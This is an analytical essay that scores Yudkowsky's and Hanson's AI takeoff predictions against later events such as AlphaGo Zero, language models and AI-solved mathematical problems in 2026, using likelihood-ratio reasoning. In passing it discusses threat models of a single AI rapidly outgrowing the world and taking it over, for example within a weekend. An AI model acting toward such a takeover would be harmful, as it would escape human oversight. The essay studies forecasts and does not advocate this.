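Yudkowsky still won the bet, and he was right that gold would come sooner than Christiano thought. The bet compared forecasts from 2021, while Epoch AI asked what people learned in July 2025 that they had not known in May. But Epoch AI's account of how the medals came about favors Christiano on continuity, because it shows no obvious jump at the end. AI had gone from solving four problems to five in a year, and ordinary public models were close behind.

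The result is evidence against one project having a large lead. Google and OpenAI solved the same five problems, and so did Harmonic, a much smaller company. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, also got a gold-level result by writing a program that organized the work of a public Google model.

### The mathematics of 2026

A year later AI was solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong user djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, so at the old pace 32 solutions would have taken at least 35 years. Treated as a single point on the trend, the half-year is a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, and larger than any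 jump in Go.

Christiano's explanation of Go fits this case less well. Famous mathematical problems have little commercial value, but they were hardly neglected, since generations of mathematicians had worked on them. The effort from AI companies was new. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents over 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

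A smooth rise in ability could still have caused the sudden rise in solved problems, because many problems of similar difficulty may be solved at almost the same time once someone is good enough to solve them. Grace describes something similar in transatlantic travel. Planes had been improving for 16 years before one crossed the ocean nonstop in 1919, and that flight was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger ships. Christiano could point to the steady improvement of the planes and Yudkowsky to the sudden change in the record. We would need to know how many less famous problems AI had solved in each earlier half-year to tell their views apart. Christiano's view predicts a steady rise through easier problems, while the sharp threshold Yudkowsky expects would mean few solutions of any difficulty until shortly before the famous problems were solved.

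A local takeoff, by contrast, should increase one project's share of the solutions as its rivals fall behind. In the fall of 2026, the major results came from several places besides OpenAI. Google DeepMind proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, as Radar Digital reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026). A startup called Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026).

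Hanson's view makes this spread likely. But DeepMind and the startup both used models that were unavailable to the public, and a laboratory might keep its best results secret, though it would give up a great deal of prestige by hiding a proof of a famous theorem.

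## How each side describes the other, checked against the record

How much AlphaGo Zero supports Yudkowsky or Hanson depends on what each had claimed before DeepMind built it. Each complained that the other misdescribed him, and their readers have argued about both complaints ever since. Most of the disputed statements are published, so anyone can check them.

### What Hanson had claimed

In MIRI's post, Yudkowsky summarized Hanson's view from memory. He wrote that Hanson doubted architecture was "much of a big deal" compared with accumulated knowledge and specialized components, and attributed humanity's advantage over chimpanzees to a one-time gain from culture. Both descriptions are accurate. On page 498 of their debate volume, Hanson wrote that superintelligences will owe their abilities mainly to content and computing, and that "their general architectural innovations will be minor additions".

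Hanson replied in 2017 that he had been talking about broad systems, not simple tools. He had already made this restriction six years before AlphaGo Zero, when he wrote on page 494 that the issue was insights into thinking "in general (vs. on particular topics)". But he did not always keep to it. On pages 497 and 498 he argued that new architecture deserved little credit for recent successes in AI, and one of his examples was Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Like AlphaGo Zero, Watson was a narrow system. If its many small contributions were evidence for Hanson's view, then AlphaGo Zero, which improved after its designers removed parts, is similar evidence against it.

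Yudkowsky was less accurate about Hanson's view of speed. He wrote that Hanson saw human knowledge as a bulwark against "rapid gains in AI capability across multiple domains at once". But Hanson accepted rapid growth and disputed only how local it would be, a position he repeated in 2011 (page 490).

Yudkowsky also wrote that on Hanson's view, laboratories like DeepMind "are not supposed to pull far ahead". They had discussed this kind of case in 2011, when Yudkowsky said that the history of technology is full of teams that got far ahead of others. Hanson answered that those teams got "way ahead on a relatively narrow thing", whereas Yudkowsky was imagining a lead in mental capacity as a whole. Yudkowsky replied that he was imagining a lead in a single, relatively narrow technology, intelligence (page 487). DeepMind's lead in Go is a small example of what Yudkowsky expected if intelligence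 is one machine, as he thought, but an ordinary lead if intelligence is a name for thousands of separate abilities, as Hanson thought.

Soares and Bensinger summarized Hanson's position as "the power is in the culture" and said he thought superintelligences couldn't outstrip the rest of humanity. The first part is a fair paraphrase, but the second is wrong. Hanson wrote that "future superintelligences will exist" (page 498), and he agreed that a machine vastly smarter than any million people would be a problem (page 454). But he doubted that such a machine would grow from almost nothing in a few weeks. He came closest to their version on page 482, where he doubted that anyone could make a mind billions of times smarter than ours just by rearranging its architecture.

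In 2012 Yudkowsky complained that Hanson treated the farming and industrial revolutions as "the one true analogy" for AI (page 500). Hanson answered that he took from such events only "a useful, if weak, data-driven prior", meaning a starting estimate that better evidence could change (page 501). But his prior was not weak in practice, because he had put the chance of Yudkowsky's scenario below 1 percent, and bringing him to even odds would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 99.

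### What Yudkowsky had claimed

In December 2008, Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky expected an AI to go from unimportant to able to take over the world within roughly a week. Hanson guessed this meant growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, or factors of ten (page 397). Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude in a week "doesn't sound right", except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point. After that, he expected it to grow by a factor of between a hundred and a million before it had nanotechnology, and to grow more afterward (page 400).

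Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, later described this exchange in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), which argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk special weight. He wrote that Yudkowsky, when pressed, suggested that economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week, once AI had nanotechnology. But the figure was Hanson's, and Yudkowsky was mostly rejecting it. Hanson mentioned economic output only afterwards, to explain what he had been measuring (page 401). Yudkowsky did allow for such growth in the final stage, so Garfinkel had some basis for his claim, but Garfinkel presented a concession as a forecast.

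In his 2013 summary, Hanson described a cheap, unnoticed AI of low ability taking over the world in, for example, a weekend (page 501). This is closer to what Yudkowsky originally said, since he defined "fast" as weeks or hours and himself adopted the image of "a brain in a box in a basement" (page 436). But Yudkowsky also said that a primitive AI improving itself was only one of several paths he considered, "albeit a major one" (page 269).

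Soares and Bensinger objected to a cruder caricature, in which Yudkowsky loved "good old-fashioned AI", programs built from hand-written symbols and rules, and thought self-improvement was the only advantage a machine could have over a brain. The record supports them on both counts. Yudkowsky dismissed nearly all of Cyc, the best-known project of that kind, as "bogus" (page 228). He also stressed speed as an advantage. A machine that thought like a person but a million times faster would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds (page 451). He expected a successful AI to spread onto thousands of times as much hardware within minutes (pages 265 and 266).

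Critics of the foom argument have the better case on the role of self-improvement. Yudkowsky himself wrote in MIRI's post that most of his argument for foom had been about self-improvement. Garfinkel describes the plan by Yudkowsky's institute to build a self-improving AI, for which it began to design a programming language, Flare. In 2001 Yudkowsky guessed that the institute's AI would surpass people "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010".

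One of Yudkowsky's defenders objected that Yudkowsky was very young at the time and has since disowned everything he wrote up to 2001. That is a good reason not to judge his present forecasts by the old ones, but it doesn't change what the institute was trying to do, which is the issue here. Soares and Bensinger conceded a related mistake, that MIRI was slow to see how far deep learning might go. Soares recalled that in January 2015 he gave deep learning a 10 to 40 percent chance of leading all the way to AGI.

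### The review of 2023

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* is the most systematic attempt to score the two men. The reviewer used only the debate volume, to limit cherry-picking of each man's best or worst remarks, and chose predictions that later events had strongly tested. For each prediction, the reviewer asked whether a believer in Yudkowsky's view or a believer in Hanson's would have been more surprised by what happened, in effect a likelihood ratio without numbers.

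| Claim (Yudkowsky for, Hanson against) | Who did better, according to the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach to AI | Yudkowsky, obviously |
| AI comes before ems | Yudkowsky, but only slightly, since both men were very unsure about dates |
| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson, clearly |
| Improvements in one AI project will not help others much | Hanson, clearly |
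| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson |
| Human content matters little with the right architecture | Unclear, perhaps Hanson by a fraction |
| Simple architectures will generalize very well | No score, since Yudkowsky probably did not make this claim in the debate |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson's record looked a little better, but could see a case for anything from a tie to a much better record for Hanson.

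Hanson leads Yudkowsky three to two on the first five claims, but only if the claims about improvements and about exchanging content count separately. The reviewer described the former as a mirror of the latter, and counting them as one leaves the two men tied at two each. The tally also covers only side predictions, because nobody can yet score the main one, whether a single project will outgrow the world.

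Readers disputed several verdicts. One would have given the claim about exchanging content to Yudkowsky, because developers mostly train new systems without reusing old ones. Others debated the reviewer's point that people can merge two networks by averaging their weights. This works for image generators and some language models, but only if the networks share the early part of their training, which rules out most pairs of large models. Yudkowsky had expected something like this, writing that the cheaper computing became, the easier it would be for each AI to learn from the raw data itself (page 280). The verdict therefore depends on what "exchange" means. Developers often build on one another's networks, as Hanson expected, but they still can't simply exchange learned content between two separately trained AIs.

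On computing power, one reader imagined sending modern chips back to 2008 without modern methods, and then the methods without the chips. The reader thought the methods alone would have taken people a long way quickly, because nobody had much use for that much computing power until they had algorithms that could exploit it. Another pointed out that a laptop can run a language model and that only training takes a lot of computing power. Yudkowsky's estimate about desktop computers was likewise about running a mind, not finding one. Someone, apparently the reviewer, replied that the models that fit on a laptop were far weaker than the best ones and could not keep learning, and that Yudkowsky had been talking about the computers of 2008, not 2023.

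Another objection was that the reviewer had been too kind to Hanson's idea of content. Hanson admired Cyc, which was built by hand and is very different from a network trained on text. By his account, the plan was to build Cyc by hand only until it could read and learn for itself (page 226). He was right that reading would matter, but wrong about what a system needs before it can start reading.

One later assessment of the review was more critical of both men, on the grounds that a prediction may have been more like astrology than forecasting if informed people still disagree about whether it came true after the time for judging it has passed.

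### A prediction that the reviewer could not find

The last claim in the table comes from a conversation between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, long after the debate. Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they design cars. He took this as a hint that the same mental machinery serves many fields. He said GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had argued for.

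The reviewer searched the volume for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find the argument. The closest passage the reviewer quoted is only about breadth of ability. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI able to do biology research about as well as people could also learn many other jobs (page 277). Such an AI might still have a very complicated design.

In the live debate, Yudkowsky said that the brain is "not a very complicated artifact" compared with the operating system Windows Vista, and that each side of the cortex has 52 major areas (page 444). Hanson thought that the head contains millions of algorithms (page 453). So they disagreed about how many distinct parts general intelligence needs. GPT-3 consists mostly of one kind of block repeated 96 times, so its design is simpler than either man's picture of the brain, and closer to Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky may have misremembered where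 he used the car example, but his larger claim on this question has support in the live debate.

Hanson could still answer that a trained network may contain a great many learned algorithms, and that these were what he meant. In 2011 he told Yudkowsky that he would call most of what fills a head "content", where Yudkowsky might call it "architecture" (page 455). Because the terms are so loose, each man can describe GPT-3 as what he expected.

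### One axis or several

After the first large language models appeared, Yudkowsky repeated his claim that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own was. He wrote that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity the models needed and by how fast they improved with more computing power. The first surprise fits his claim, but the second does not, because in the debate he had expected algorithms to matter far more than hardware, while Hanson had given hardware more weight.

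Garfinkel emphasized this second point. He thought Hanson's side fitted the previous decade better, because computing and data had clearly been central to progress. In the comments he added that he did not want to defend Hanson's performance as great, because Hanson had been enthusiastic about Cyc and about large numbers of separate modules. One of Garfinkel's critics was amazed that anyone could think the decade vindicated Hanson. Another wrote that Christiano thought Hanson's predictions had turned out particularly badly, but then corrected this, because Christiano thought Hanson looked better than Yudkowsky on whether progress would be sudden and whether projects would stay competitive.

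A third reading is that deep learning was mostly "orthogonal" to the line. On this view it departed from both men's expectations in a direction that neither had considered. This can be true even if Yudkowsky's claim is also true. Let the first number in each pair stand for how simple a design turns out to be enough, and the second for how much computing it needs. Put Hanson's best guess at (0, 0), Yudkowsky's at (1, 0) and the outcome at (2, 3), with a bell curve of standard deviation 1 in each direction. The squared distance from the outcome is 4 + 9 = 13 for Hanson and 1 + 9 = 10 for Yudkowsky, so the likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favor is

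e^((13 − 10)/2) = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5

Both men missed by the same amount on computing, so those errors cancel and Yudkowsky comes out ahead. But someone who had guessed (2, 3) would beat him by e^5, or about 148 to 1.

The result also changes if the two men disagreed about computing. If Hanson's guess was (0, 1), his squared distance falls to 8 and the ratio becomes e^((8 − 10)/2), or about 0.37, which favors Hanson by 2.7 to 1. These positions are invented, but AlphaGo Zero raises the same difficulty. Someone who looks only at its design, which was simpler than its predecessor's, will score it for Yudkowsky and leave out the thousands of specialized chips used to train it.

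### Predicting and fitting afterwards

Both men knew that it is easier to explain the past than to predict the future. Hanson argued that people can invent theories far too easily, so they should apply to the distant future only theories that have already proved useful on familiar problems (pages 270 and 271). Yudkowsky replied that several theories can fit the same history and still disagree about what comes next (pages 288 to 291). One of his examples was Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power. Suppose that computing power y grows at a rate m, multiplied by the speed s at which researchers think:

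dy/dt = m·s·y

Human researchers have always thought at about the same speed, so s has been 1, and the past looks just as it would if researchers' speed made no difference. The two theories separate only when researchers start to run on the chips they design. Then s equals y, and

dy/dt = m·y², which gives y = 1/(1 − m·t)

If computing power doubles every 18 months, m is about 0.46 a year, and this formula goes to infinity after about 2.2 years. Under the theory that researchers' speed makes no difference, computing power rises less than threefold in that time. We can't tell which is right from data collected before the change, however much of it we have.

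Hanson preferred models that hundreds of economists had spent decades testing (page 294). Yudkowsky read Hanson's own paper on growth with machine intelligence and objected that it never considered minds faster than human ones. He asked how to decide whether a model still counts as tested after someone has changed it (page 295). Hanson answered that standard models combine the number of workers, their hours and their speed into a single quantity of labor (page 296). The 2023 reviewer thought Hanson's policy of relying on tested models had held up well, although Hanson still made the mistake of backing Cyc. Hanson used ordinary economics to predict that AI designs would converge and that advances would spread, while Yudkowsky based his expectations about computing largely on human evolution, and they mostly proved wrong.

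People can reconcile a theory with nearly any result if it doesn't state probabilities. If Go programs had stayed weak, Yudkowsky's supporters could have said that the crucial insights were still missing, and Hanson's that the programs lacked content. But the probabilities of an event and of its absence must sum to 1, so a result can favor a theory only if the opposite result would have counted against it. Anyone who cites AlphaGo Zero as evidence for a local takeoff must therefore accept that a local takeoff would have looked less likely without such a program.

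Yudkowsky later recalled that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, had given AlphaGo a 20 percent chance of beating Lee Sedol, and that he had not disagreed at the time. A reader found that two public forecasting sites had stood at about 65 percent just before the match, though Yudkowsky may have had another source in mind. If his own figure was 20 percent, AlphaGo's win favors someone who said 65 percent over him by a factor of 3.25. On that assumption, the win favors Yudkowsky over Hanson only if Hanson would have given less than 20 percent, and nobody can check that without a figure from Hanson.

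A passage by Yudkowsky on pages 274 and 275 comes closest to a usable forecast. He described an AI that its programmers only partly understand. It does a number of tasks very well but cannot redesign itself, and it improves fairly smoothly because researchers push it along, perhaps up to average human ability. He supposed that it already used a huge amount of hardware or gained little from more, which would explain why extra hardware alone would not make it foom. He thought this path unlikely and wrote that it "would count as a hit against me to some degree". The passage describes language models in their first years well, so by his own standard their rise was some evidence against his view.

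Yudkowsky also listed developments that should not happen if he was right. In one, researchers push an AI to the level of a very smart person and then a little beyond, and it keeps improving smoothly without an intelligence explosion. AI systems that solve famous mathematical problems and help with AI research are starting to test this. But he gave no date and no measure of "a roughly human level", so his supporters can still reply that the test has not begun.

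In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson could each have given a probability for a usable forecast about Go, such as "By the end of 2020, a program that has studied no human games will beat the world's best player." If Yudkowsky had said 20 percent and Hanson 10 percent, the evidence would have favored Yudkowsky by 2 to 1 if the forecast came true and Hanson by 1.125 to 1 if it did not.

This would have tested how well they could forecast progress in Go. To connect Go with takeoff, each would also have had to estimate how likely such a program was in a world headed for a local takeoff and in one headed for a shared takeoff. Yudkowsky's 20 percent might have been an average of 25 percent in the first world and 15 percent in the second. If he thought the two worlds equally likely, the program's arrival would have raised his probability of a local takeoff from 50 to 62.5 percent. Hanson might have said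 10 percent in both worlds, so its arrival would not have changed his probability, and the two would have learned nine years earlier that they disagreed about whether Go was relevant.
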